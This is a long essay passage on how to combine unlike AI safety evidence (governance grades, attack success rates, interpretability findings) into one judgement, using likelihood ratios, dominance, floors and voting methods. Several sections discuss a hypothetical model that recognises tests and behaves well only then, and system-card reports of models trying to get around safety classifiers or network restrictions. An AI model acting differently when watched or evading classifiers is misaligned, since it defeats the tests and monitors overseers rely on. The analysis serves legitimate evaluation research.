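Another reply is to give the levels a meaning that doesn't depend on the fitted statistical model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of task demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural sciences. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 test items. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success. For Llama-3.1-405B, this is 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. Adding new models doesn't change this figure, and stretching the scale would require changing the levels in the rubric.

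Zhou and colleagues intend these to be ratio scales, with level 6 twice as demanding as level 3. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can solve an item at level *l*. They apply this rule to every dimension to make the levels comparable. They also note that researchers usually treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales, but this describes common practice, not the scales themselves.

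The ratio claim does not fit their own curves. On their interpretation, doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success, and halving the demand doubles the log-odds. At level 4.3, Llama's log-odds are zero, which means an even chance of success. Twice zero is zero, so its chance should also be even at level 2.15, but the fitted curve gives a much higher one. The rule about people doesn't establish ratios of difficulty either. By that rule, one person in 100 can solve an item at level 3 and one in 100,000 can solve an item at level 6, so the second item is twice as demanding measured by level but 1,000 times as demanding measured by rarity. Choosing the logarithm of rarity over rarity itself is a convention, much like choosing θ over φ.

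Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked whether each level really is about ten times rarer than the last. They collected people's results on five sets of reasoning and school tests, and asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do on each item. They then calculated how much rarer success becomes with each level:

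| Dimension | Factor per level |
|---|---|
| Volume (time needed to read and complete the task) | about 32 |
| Attention | about 17 |
| Metacognition | about 6.7 |
| Knowledge | about 5.1 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 |

By these estimates, a three-level increase in volume makes success about 33,000 times rarer, while the same increase in knowledge makes it only about 130 times rarer. So the original levels weren't comparable across dimensions. Using a separate conversion factor for each dimension could help for the first four rows of the table, but not for comprehension, where people's success barely changes as the rated level rises.

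The estimates for the world's population are also uncertain. Romero and colleagues tested the method by having language models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83.

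Even a perfect calibration would show only which levels of different abilities are equally rare among people. It wouldn't show whether a level of reasoning is worth giving up for a level of knowledge, so the scales would share a unit but still not be commensurable in the way a combined score requires. A similar anchor for safety tests might be the share of attackers who can make the system cause a given harm. That might put different attacks on one scale, but it has no obvious equivalent for a developer's whistleblowing policy.

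### Correlation and importance

A model combining governance, behaviour and internal findings would also assume that all three reflect one trait, and fitting it doesn't prove that the trait exists. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics item and a reading item. If a model's response curves can fall as well as rise, it can fit both items on a single scale that mixes the two skills.

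Some connection between governance and behaviour is plausible, since a well-run developer may train its models more carefully. But a developer with good policies can still have a model that is easy to attack, and one with weak policies can have a model that refuses almost everything. Published grades provide little evidence of how common such cases are, because all of a developer's models share its grade. With nine developers, an observed correlation of 0.6 between grades and test results would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.9.

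More data would give a better estimate of the correlation, but it wouldn't show how much each kind of evidence should count. In the two-parameter model, a system's passes affect its estimated trait only through the sum of the passed items' discriminations, so the discriminations act as weights. An item gets a large weight if passing it goes along with passing the others. Swing weights instead measure how much an improvement matters to the people deciding. A plan for reporting accidents might be uncorrelated with refusing harmful requests and so get a weight near zero, even if it would matter most after an accident.

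Items that every model passes get no weight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed them before fitting, which makes sense when the aim is to tell models apart. But if every model in the sample refused requests to help build a biological weapon, those requests would drop out of the scale, even though a failure on one of them could be the worst result in the suite.

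## Can the findings be added as evidence for one claim?

In a latent-trait model, a result gets more weight the more closely it goes along with the other results. An analyst could instead weight each result by how strongly it supports one stated claim over a rival. Suppose the claim is that a system gives harmful answers to 1% of a certain kind of request, and the rival claim is that it does so for only 0.5%. We can call these elevated risk and acceptable risk. For each finding, the analyst estimates how probable it would be under each claim. The probability under elevated risk divided by the probability under acceptable risk is the finding's likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule,

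odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are the probability of elevated risk divided by the probability of acceptable risk.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the unit is the bit. A finding that is four times as probable under elevated risk as under acceptable risk gives 2 bits of evidence for elevated risk, one that is half as probable gives 1 bit for acceptable risk, and one that is equally probable under both gives 0 bits.

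### Why unlike findings can share a unit

The points schemes for systems X and Y failed because recoding one measure could reverse the result. Recoding a finding doesn't change its likelihood ratio. The probability that reviewers give a B is the same whether a B is coded as 3 or 65. For a continuous measure such as an activation, doubling all the numbers halves both probability densities, so their ratio stays the same. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every finding's contribution by the same constant, and zero is fixed because it means no evidence either way. Bits are therefore a ratio scale with one unit for all findings, so adding them is meaningful even when the findings are a letter, a count and a paragraph of prose.

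The probabilities determine how much each finding adds to the total, so nobody has to decide how many percentage points of failures are worth one letter grade. But the total measures only how strongly the findings support a claim, not how bad it would be if the claim were true.

The findings must also all bear on the same pair of hypotheses. Three bits of evidence that a model has a low rate of harmful answers can't be added to two bits of evidence that its developer would report an accident.

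Simple addition also requires conditional independence: if we knew which claim was true, learning one finding would not change the probability of another. As in a latent-trait model, grades from reviewers who have already seen the benchmark results break this condition. Without independence, the analyst has to use the more general rule

bits from A and B together = bits from A + bits from B given A,

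and the last term requires a model of how the findings are related.

Test results may also not be independent if the claim is vague. Suppose acceptable risk means a harm rate of 0.1%, and elevated risk means a rate of either 0.5% or 5%, with equal probability. If a system answers 520 prompts without a harmful response, that is 4.0 bits of evidence for acceptable risk. The same result on 520 new prompts adds only 3.0 bits, because the first test has all but ruled out the 5% rate, which leaves 0.5%, and that is harder to tell apart from 0.1%.

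### A clean test in bits

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a safety test can provide. Suppose the harm rate is *p*₁ under elevated risk and *p*₀ under acceptable risk, and a system gives *k* harmful answers to *n* independent prompts. The likelihood ratio is

(*p*₁/*p*₀)^*k* × [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^(*n* − *k*).

With rates of 1% and 0.5%, each harmful answer carries 1 bit towards elevated risk, and each harmless answer carries about 0.0073 bits towards acceptable risk. 520 harmless answers carry 3.78 bits towards acceptable risk. One harmful answer and 519 harmless ones still carry 2.77 bits towards acceptable risk, because a system with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. The evidence favours elevated risk only if at least four of the 520 answers are harmful.

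| Harm rates compared | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits towards the lower rate | 2.77 bits towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.38 bits towards the lower rate | 0.63 bits towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.04 bits towards the lower rate | 0.96 bits towards the higher rate |

When the harm is rare, a clean result is likely under either hypothesis, so it is weak evidence for one over the other. Kaur calculates that for a clean result to shift the odds by a factor of ten, a test needs 458 prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%, 4,602 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, and 46,049 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. The largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100 prompts.

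Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that a single result can produce within a given testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result reaches the ceiling for safety, and rescoring or aggregating the same answers cannot raise it. Having a stricter judge reassess the answers can help, because this changes which answers count as harmful and therefore the rates being compared.

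Related prompts reduce the evidence further. Test designers often write many variants of one template, and a system that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in families of ten and the correlation within a family is 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts then carries about 2 bits of evidence instead of 3.78. Kaur calls this correction a first approximation.

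The same calculation works for a skilled attacker who adapts to the system's answers, but the whole campaign then counts as one trial. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of elevated-risk systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence towards acceptable risk. If it would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits. An attack success rate gives only one of the two probabilities, so it can't show how strong the evidence from a failed attack is, even when the test is otherwise valid. Testers can estimate the success rate against dangerous systems by running the campaign on a model they know is dangerous. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report the results.

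Developers often omit even simpler figures. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. It was in the Claude 2 model card, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a single response is harmful.

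Kaur warns that it is invalid to compare bits for a claim about whether a model is capable of a behaviour at all with bits for a claim about how often the behaviour occurs. For example, if a harmful output has a 1% chance of being a false positive, reproducing it provides 6.6 bits in favour of "this model can produce such an output" over "it cannot". This is about 18 times the 0.375 bits from a clean test at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, but that test concerns how often the output occurs.

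Using bits to combine a test result with an interpretability finding goes beyond Kaur's results. Kaur works out the ceiling in full only for clean benchmark results. Interpretability findings would need their own model of how the evidence arises, and Kaur has not worked out how to combine ceilings from different kinds of evidence. Kaur also doubts that the idea would work in real safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy), which mix qualitative and quantitative reasoning.

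### When Y recognises the test

Suppose that testers give Y a new test of 520 prompts, separate from the one with the 2% attack success rate, and Y gives no harmful answers. With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, this carries 3.78 bits towards acceptable risk. Y also has an internal representation of being tested, and suppressing it raised harmful answers. An expert judges that researchers would find this in 40% of elevated-risk systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so it carries 2 bits towards elevated risk. Before seeing either result, the analyst put the odds of elevated risk at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If the findings are conditionally independent, the calculation in bits is

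−2 − 3.78 + 2 = −3.78.

This gives odds of about 0.07, so the probability of elevated risk is about 7%.

But the interpretability finding also bears on the test. Suppose it implies that, under either hypothesis, there was a 50% chance that Y recognised the new test and behaved well throughout. Otherwise Y answered as it would in ordinary use. An elevated-risk system that doesn't recognise the test has a 0.5% chance of a clean result, and an acceptable one has a 7.4% chance. Allowing for recognition, the chances become

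- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.503 under elevated risk
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.074 = 0.537 under acceptable risk.

These are nearly equal, so the clean test now carries only about 0.1 bits. The probability of elevated risk is about 48%.

Even a small chance of recognition matters:

| Chance that Y recognised the test | Bits towards acceptable risk from the clean test | Probability of elevated risk |
|---|---|---|
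| 0% | 3.8 | 7% |
| 1% | 2.4 | 16% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 39% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 48% |

A 1% chance of recognition is enough to matter because it is about twice the chance that an elevated-risk system would pass the test honestly.

The difference could change the decision about deploying Y. If deploying an unsafe system would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the rule Kaur uses is to deploy when the odds of elevated risk are at most 1 to 10. Y meets that threshold if the findings are independent, but not if there was even a 1% chance that it recognised the test.

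More testing of the same kind doesn't help. If Y has a 50% chance of recognising both this test and a second one like it, and passes both, the two results together carry less than 0.01 bits of evidence. The second clean result slightly weakens the case for safety, because recognition explains two perfect results better than a low harm rate does. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, everything the testers observe depends on that strategy, which limits how much all their tests together can reveal.

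The result also depends on how recognition works. If Y recognises each prompt separately, with a 50% chance each time, its harm rates on the test are 0.5% and 0.25% instead of 1% and 0.5%. The clean test gives 1.9 bits of evidence for acceptable risk, and the probability of elevated risk is 21%. A clean result can count against Y if elevated-risk systems are more likely to recognise tests. If Y has an 80% chance of recognising the whole test under elevated risk and a 20% chance under acceptable risk, a clean result gives 1.6 bits of evidence for elevated risk.

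A clean test result therefore doesn't have a fixed number of bits that an analyst can add to the rest. The same result might provide 3.8 bits for a system that can't recognise tests and 0.1 bits for Y. A weighted sum has the same problem if the panel's trade-offs change when a model recognises tests. The analyst can still add the bits for Y, but only after recalculating the test's weight using the interpretability finding.

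Testers could recover some of the lost evidence by running the 520 prompts again with the representation suppressed. If suppression removes Y's ability to recognise the test and does no other damage, a clean result would again provide close to 3.78 bits of evidence. Five harmful answers would provide 1.3 bits towards elevated risk.

Likelihood ratios also correctly handle systems in which a search found nothing, such as X. Suppose half of elevated-risk systems and an eighth of acceptable ones have a representation like Y's. If the search detects 80% of these representations and never reports one that isn't there, finding one adds 2 bits of evidence for elevated risk, and finding nothing adds 0.58 bits for acceptable risk. If the search detects only 30%, finding nothing adds 0.18 bits for acceptable risk, and if nobody searched, there is no evidence to add.

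### What a governance grade is evidence of

A governance grade could be direct evidence about a model's harm rate, but we can't learn from an index of nine companies how often developers of elevated-risk systems and developers of acceptable ones get each grade, so any likelihood ratio would be mostly guesswork. Grades are often more useful for judging whether to trust a developer's reports. A company with a strong whistleblowing policy and outside auditors would find it harder to hide a bad test result or to rerun a test until the model passed.

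In the simplest model, reporting problems have the same effect as test recognition. Suppose a developer reports a clean result on 520 prompts, but might have reported one whatever the test showed. If the chance of this is 1% for X's developer, which has a B, and 10% for Y's, which has a C, then the report provides 2.4 bits for X and 0.7 bits for Y, leaving aside Y's ability to recognise tests. The better grade adds about 1.8 bits in this example, but the chances are invented, and the published descriptions of the grades give no such figures.

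If an independent body had run both tests, each report would carry 3.8 bits and the grades would add nothing through this route. So a grade can't be converted into test evidence at a fixed rate either. The grade matters most when the developer ran the test and outsiders can't check it. If both developers published complete records of their tests, much of the difference between a B and a C would disappear from the calculation.

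Other parts of a governance grade concern different claims. A plan for responding to accidents may be good evidence that a developer will limit the damage after a failure, but it is little evidence of how often the developer's model fails. An analyst could weigh the grade as evidence for a second claim, about limiting damage, but the total for that claim would remain separate from the total for the claim about how often the model fails.

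### Asking experts for probabilities

The likelihood ratio of 4 for Y's interpretability finding has to come from experts, because no sampling formula can supply it. An analyst might ask them how many of 100 elevated-risk systems, and how many of 100 acceptable ones, would produce the same result under the same search and intervention. Their answers are predictions rather than value judgements like those behind swing weights, so researchers could in principle check them against a large set of models with known harm rates.

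Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried something similar with Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware with a language model's help, if a given exercise was the hardest one the model could solve. The experts saw five exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. The researchers also gave them a baseline from another study, in which professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success without a language model.

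The experts worked in two groups. For each exercise they wrote down an estimate, discussed it within their group and then revised it. Seven experts gave estimates for every exercise, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. For the easiest exercise, the final answers in the raw data range from 25.5% to 30%. For the hardest, the three remaining members of one group answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other group both answered 38%.

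The groups disagreed about what the exercises show. The first group thought many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The second group thought real malware development is messier than isolated exercises and few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such exercises won't help, and that researchers should measure the real task more directly, for example by testing how much a model improves people's performance.

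Their small sample can't show how common either view is among experts. The answers within a group also aren't independent. On the fourth exercise, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after talking with two colleagues whose first estimates were 55% and 60%. Counting the five final answers as five separate pieces of evidence would therefore exaggerate what the panel knows. Participants also had only 15 minutes for each exercise, and some felt pushed to raise their estimates because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

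It would be a mistake to convert these answers into bits and add them to the evidence about Y. A likelihood ratio describes how a finding changes our beliefs about a fact that stays the same. The experts were estimating how much a more capable model would raise an attack's chance of succeeding, which is a change in the fact itself. Going from 25% to 70% therefore multiplies the odds of success by seven, but that seven is not a likelihood ratio.

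The spread still suggests how far apart answers about Y's finding could be. If the experts' likelihood ratios ranged from 1 to 8 instead of agreeing on 4, the probability of elevated risk would range from 2% to 13% if the findings were independent, and from 19% to 65% if there were a 50% chance that Y recognised the test. An analyst should report both ranges. Because they don't overlap, it would be worth finding out whether Y recognised the test before trying to get the experts to agree.

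*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) later expanded this kind of elicitation to models with tens of parameters, each of which experts estimate at five levels of AI capability. The experts also give confidence intervals, and they have more time because the two rounds don't happen in a single meeting.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use such a model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to translate companies' danger thresholds into expected harm. Most of their inputs for cyberattacks, including the probabilities that attacks succeed, are their own illustrative assumptions, which they would like to replace with elicited estimates and incident data. For biological weapons, they judge the evidence too limited to support a number and list what is missing instead. Someone weighing an interpretability finding should also be able to list the missing evidence instead of assigning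 a number.

### Qualitative findings in Bayesian syntheses

Health researchers have been combining written findings with statistics in this way for longer. In 2002, a team studying what affects the uptake of childhood immunisation combined 11 qualitative studies with 32 quantitative ones. They concluded that reviewers who used only one kind might miss relevant factors or misjudge their importance.

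Mays, Pope and Popay describe the usual procedure in *Details of Approaches to Synthesis*. Researchers use the qualitative studies to set a prior distribution, which is how probable they consider different effects before seeing the statistics, and then update it with the quantitative studies. The qualitative studies can also suggest factors that no quantitative study measured. Mays and colleagues report that the method is hard to do well and that qualitative researchers may object to their evidence counting only towards the prior.

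In principle, the order makes no difference. If Y's interpretability finding comes first, it moves the odds of elevated risk from 1:4 to 1:1, and the clean test then moves them to the same final odds as before. The objection has more force in practice, because the person who sets the prior also decides how much weight to give a set of interviews. Van Grootel notes in *Using Bayesian information for matching qualitative and quantitative sources* that researchers have few examples to follow, and works through a four-step method that uses a prior built from qualitative evidence.

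In *A Bayesian method for the synthesis of evidence*, Voils, Hasselblad and colleagues (2009) treated both qualitative and quantitative studies as data on whether people with HIV are more likely to take their medication when the regimen is simpler. The qualitative findings gave an estimate of 0.288, with a plausible range of 0.214 to 0.441, and the quantitative findings gave 0.272, with a range of 0.118 to 0.437. The combined estimate was 0.299, with a range of 0.267 to 0.334. If the two estimates were independent and roughly normal, simple pooling would give a range about 0.18 wide instead of 0.07, so the extra precision probably depends on other modelling choices.

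Voils and colleagues declined to combine another pair of findings because their ranges didn't overlap, although the calculation would still have produced a result. When two kinds of study disagree this strongly, they may not be measuring the same thing, and an average would hide the disagreement. A similar check would be useful for AI systems if, for example, an interpretability study and a large behavioural test gave incompatible estimates of how often a model deceives users.

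Missing findings need to be handled separately. *Bayesian data augmentation methods for the synthesis of qualitative and quantitative research* ranks ten factors that affect whether people take HIV medication. Where a study did not examine a factor, the method treats that finding as missing data, whereas a points scheme might score it as zero.

Another option is to show experts all the evidence at once. The *Protocol for evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of ePrescribing systems*, a plan for assessing hospital prescribing software, proposes giving experts the qualitative and quantitative data together, then asking them for a probability distribution for the software's effectiveness. Experts can then interpret each finding in light of the others. For example, they might trust a fall in medication errors more if the software was introduced successfully and staff liked it.

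A panel that saw all the evidence about Y could discount the clean test without writing down a model of recognition. But if it put the probability of elevated risk at 48%, nobody else could tell whether it had discounted the test or started from a higher prior. Asking the panel for a probability before it sees the evidence, and again after each finding, would show which it had done.

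## What can be concluded without a common scale?

Swing weights, latent-trait models and likelihood ratios all require judgements or assumptions that the findings don't supply, but some comparisons require only a ranking within each measure. A governance grade of B is better than a C, a 2% attack success rate is better than 8%, and an interpretability search that finds nothing concerning is better than one that finds a representation of being tested and shows that suppressing it makes the model give more harmful answers.

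Dominance uses only these orders. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because X has the better grade and finding while Y has the lower attack success rate. But both would dominate a third system with a C, a 9% rate and the same finding as Y, so a buyer could drop that system without choosing any weights.

If one system dominates another, it gets the higher weighted score under every coding that keeps the levels in order and every set of positive weights. If neither dominates and they aren't equal, each is better on at least one measure, and giving nearly all the weight to a measure on which one system is better puts that system ahead. So without further limits on the coding or the weights, dominance is the only ground for ranking one system above another.

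Unfortunately, one system rarely dominates another. If independent coin tosses decided which of two systems was better on each of *n* measures, one would dominate the other with probability 2 × (1/2)^*n*, which is 25% for three measures and 0.2% for ten. Correlated measures make dominance more common, but a difference as small as 2.0% against 2.1% can prevent it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model has the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit. But according to figures that cheema reports, internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a choice in a slightly larger share of its audit transcripts than of Opus 5's. If a lower share is better, neither model dominates the other.

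### Floors, and what an average can hide

A floor is a stated minimum standard on one measure. Setting one requires a way to order results on that measure, but no way to convert them to another measure's scale. Suppose a school accepts a chatbot only if the developer has a governance grade of at least C, the attack success rate is at most 10%, and no search has found that suppressing a representation of being tested raises harmful answers. X passes and Y fails. If the school lowers the attack limit to 5%, X fails too and the school buys neither. A ranking of X and Y could not show that both are unacceptable.

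A system that fails a critical requirement can still have the highest weighted average, whatever the weights. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves this for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Suppose the critical measure has weight *w*, where *w* is less than 1. One system scores 0 on that measure and 1 on all the others, so its average is 1 − *w*. Another scores *b* on everything, where *b* is between 0 and 1 − *w*, so its average is *b*, which is lower.

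The first panel gives governance a weight of 0.2, the attack success rate 0.5 and the interpretability finding 0.3. With these weights, a system with no successful attacks, a clean search and a developer graded F scores 0.8, which is higher than X's 0.76. A school that requires at least a C for governance would have excluded it. Giving governance more weight makes such cases rarer but can't rule them out. Scoring each system by its lowest value would penalise the F, but this requires levels that are comparable across measures.

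Lonkar still sees a use for averages, which is to rank the systems that have passed every floor.

Floors on error rates should apply to the true rate, so Lonkar recommends comparing the floor with an upper confidence bound. With 100 attempts on each system, the one-sided 95% bounds are about 14% for X and 6% for Y. X's 8% therefore doesn't establish that its true rate is below 10%, and if it kept failing at that rate, the school would need about 650 attempts to show this. Even a test with no failures needs

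ln(0.05)/ln(1 − η)

independent attempts to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most η. This is 59 attempts for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

Floors are crude near the boundary. A system with a true rate of 9.9% passes and one with 10.1% fails, however much better the second is on other measures. Floors suit requirements that people would refuse to trade away anyway. The minimum has to be set before anyone sees the results, or a developer could set it just below what its system achieved.

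### When the weights are only roughly known

People who can't settle on exact weights may still agree on a range. Take the values that the panel gave X and Y by judging how much each change in level matters: 0.8 and 0.5 for governance, 0.6 and 0.9 for the attack success rate, and 1 and 0 for the interpretability finding. If the three weights are *g*, *a* and *i*, X's lead over Y is

0.3*g* − 0.3*a* + *i*.

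The weights add up to 1, so we can replace *a* with 1 − *g* − *i*. X then leads whenever

0.6*g* + 1.3*i* > 0.3.

If *i* is above 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, this holds even when governance has no weight at all. Someone who puts the finding's weight anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6 can therefore stop there, because X leads throughout that range. Y leads only in this region:

| Weight of the finding | Y leads if governance has less than | The attack success rate then has more than |
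|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| above 0.23 | never | never |

So Y needs the attack success rate to carry more than half of the total weight. The second panel, which gave it 77%, is inside the region. The limit of 0.23 depends on the value curve for failure rates, but not on the exact value of a B. With the curve that gave X 0.4 and Y 0.8, the limit rises to 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29.

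Analysts sometimes summarise such a result as the share of possible weights that favours each system. The share depends on how they draw the weights. One method draws evenly from all sets of three weights that add up to 1. Another draws each measure's swing evenly between 0 and 100 points, then divides each swing by the total.

| What is known about the weights | X's share, drawing weight sets evenly | X's share, drawing swings evenly |
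|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 95% |
| The attack success rate has the largest | 65% | 85% |
| Attack success rate, then finding, then governance | 78% | 93% |

Drawing swings evenly produces fewer lopsided sets of weights, and Y wins only with a lopsided set. Both panels put the swings in the order shown in the last row, yet they disagree about which system is safer. A share of 78% is not a 78% probability that X is safer, and neither method of drawing is more neutral than the other. The limit of 0.23 is better to publish because it doesn't depend on the method.

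Reporting such limits would help readers of real indices. In *Composite environmental indices*, Stevens (2023; not the Stevens who classified the scale types) describes a study in which alternative weights would have moved 67 countries by at least 30 places in the Environmental Performance Index.

### Majorities and vetoes

Outranking methods use weights as votes rather than as exchange rates between measures. The best known are the ELECTRE methods, which Bernard Roy began developing in France in the 1960s. In the basic version, one system outranks another if the measures on which it is at least as good carry a large enough share of the total weight, and it is not so much worse on any other measure that a veto applies.

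Suppose the required share is 60%, and the panels meant their points as votes. The first panel's votes split evenly between X and Y, so neither outranks the other. The second panel gives Y 77% of its votes, so Y outranks X. But if a finding like Y's bars a system from outranking one with a clean search, the second panel can't rank the two either, which is different from judging them equally safe.

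All of this works with ordinal data, because it uses only the order of results on each measure. The analyst can write a veto as a pair of levels, such as "an F never outranks a B". But a lead of 0.1 percentage points counts for as many votes as a lead of 50, unless the analyst sets a margin below which two results count as equal.

Majorities can also go round in a circle. Consider a third system, Z, with one vote for each measure:

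| | Governance grade | Attack success rate | Effect of suppressing a representation of being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | B | 8% | None found to suppress |
| Y | C | 2% | More harmful answers |
| Z | A | 5% | Many more harmful answers than in Y |

X beats Y on governance and the finding, Y beats Z on attacks and the finding, and Z beats X on governance and attacks. X came out ahead of Y before Z was added, but now every system loses to another. Requiring more than two-thirds of the votes prevents this cycle, but with three equal measures, that means one system must be at least as good as the other on all three. The veto works better here because it stops Z from outranking X, which leaves X ahead of Y and Y ahead of Z.

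In *Meaningful, Useful and legitimate information*, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2023) give an example in which seven examiners rank four candidates. Adding up the ranks produces a winner, but removing the last-placed candidate swaps the top two. Comparing the remaining three in pairs by majority produces no winner, because each beats one and loses to another. They call the sum of ranks useful but not legitimate, because people can manipulate it. They call majority comparison legitimate but useless, because it may not produce a winner. "Useless" seems too strong, since the method gives a winner whenever one option beats all the others.

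### "Very low" and "low" in Anthropic's system cards

Developers often summarize a long review of mixed evidence in a brief verbal rating. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned actions by its models "very low", though higher than before Claude Mythos Preview. In the September card for Opus 5.5, it rated the risk from misalignment "low". The cards don't support the conclusion that Opus 5.5 is the riskier model.

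Anthropic had already changed the rating in its August 2026 Risk Report, before Opus 5.5 came out. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. So it changed the rating because of what it had learned about model behaviour in such evaluations, while the newest model was getting record scores on the behavioural audit.

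Anthropic's main argument about Opus 5 was a comparison with Fable 5. It judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and did not appear to have more concerning alignment properties, so it saw no reason to raise its assessment of the risk. Monitoring caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It found no deliberate underperformance on tests. In two evaluations of covert action, Opus 5 went undetected more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview.

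This argument resembles dominance, since a model that is no worse than Fable 5 in any relevant respect shouldn't pose more risk. It requires no common scale, but the comparison must cover every relevant respect. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic decided not to run a test because of a comparison that doesn't necessarily justify skipping it. Opus 5 also inherited its rating from the earlier models, so any mistake about them would carry over.

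The summary of the Opus 5.5 card refers readers to the August report, where Anthropic argues from claims that are themselves worded as levels. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The four claims supporting it are worded more weakly, two as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much the evidence behind them overlaps. Suppose the starting probability is 50%, and each line of evidence alone would lower it to 20% for "unlikely" or 35% for "somewhat unlikely". If the four lines are independent given the truth, together they lower it to about 2%. If they all rest on the same observations, it may stay near 20%.

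The two ratings can be ordered, since Anthropic wrote "low rather than very low". They don't show how much the risk rose, because neither card gives a probability. The ratings also cover different outcomes, "significantly harmful outcomes" in the Opus 5 card and "catastrophic harm", which is presumably narrower, in the Opus 5.5 card. The August report has a section of definitions, which is a good starting point for comparing the words.

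Anthropic had already used "very low" for more than one level of risk. It rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and then rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than" for earlier models. In June 2026, it corrected the summary of the Fable 5 card from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Anyone who read only the uncorrected summary would have seen no change in September.

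Outsiders can dispute a rating without proposing another one. In February 2026, Anthropic made the case that the risk from automated research was very low. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concludes that the case doesn't adequately support the rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next models, thezvi tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low, but calls close judgements about risk categories "a function of vibes". thezvi also asks what higher result would have triggered the next threshold for biological risk. Publishing the minimum result in advance would answer that. A similar list of the results that would move misalignment risk from one rating to the next would let outsiders check the rating.

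### One number or a profile

The case for a single score is mostly practical. A buyer has to choose one system, and few people will read a table of thirty results. Stevens notes that composite environmental indices attract political and media attention and help citizens hold governments to account. A fixed formula also makes it harder for a developer with ten separate results to advertise only the best two.

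A published score can be read selectively too. Stevens describes how a director of two dairy farmers' organisations in New Zealand cited the country's high rank in a prosperity index as evidence that its farming did less environmental harm than farming elsewhere, despite decades of research suggesting otherwise. Countries' ranks in two well-known environmental indices for 2018 differed by 45 places on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a government can often pick the index that suits it. A commitment to report everything on the list protects against selective reading, and a profile with floors can include that commitment.

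Such a profile can also support a decision. If X passes every floor and Y fails on the interpretability finding, the school knows which to buy and Y's developer knows what to fix. If several systems pass, the school can choose by price or by the measure it cares about most. Floors are less helpful to a newspaper that wants to rank nine companies, or to a regulator that must decide which of five failing systems to inspect first.

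Roberts and Tsoukiàs argue that avoiding arbitrary arithmetic isn't enough, because evidence for a decision should be true, meaningful, useful and legitimate, and none of these properties guarantees another. In their example, a city rates its air by the worst of four pollutant scores. One policy would bring all four scores to 7. Another would bring three down to 1, 2 and 1 but leave ozone at 8. The first policy is better by the worst score. They consider this statement meaningful but useless for comparing policies, although the worst score is useful for deciding when to warn the public. They argue that an average would be far more useful for comparing policies, but meaningless.

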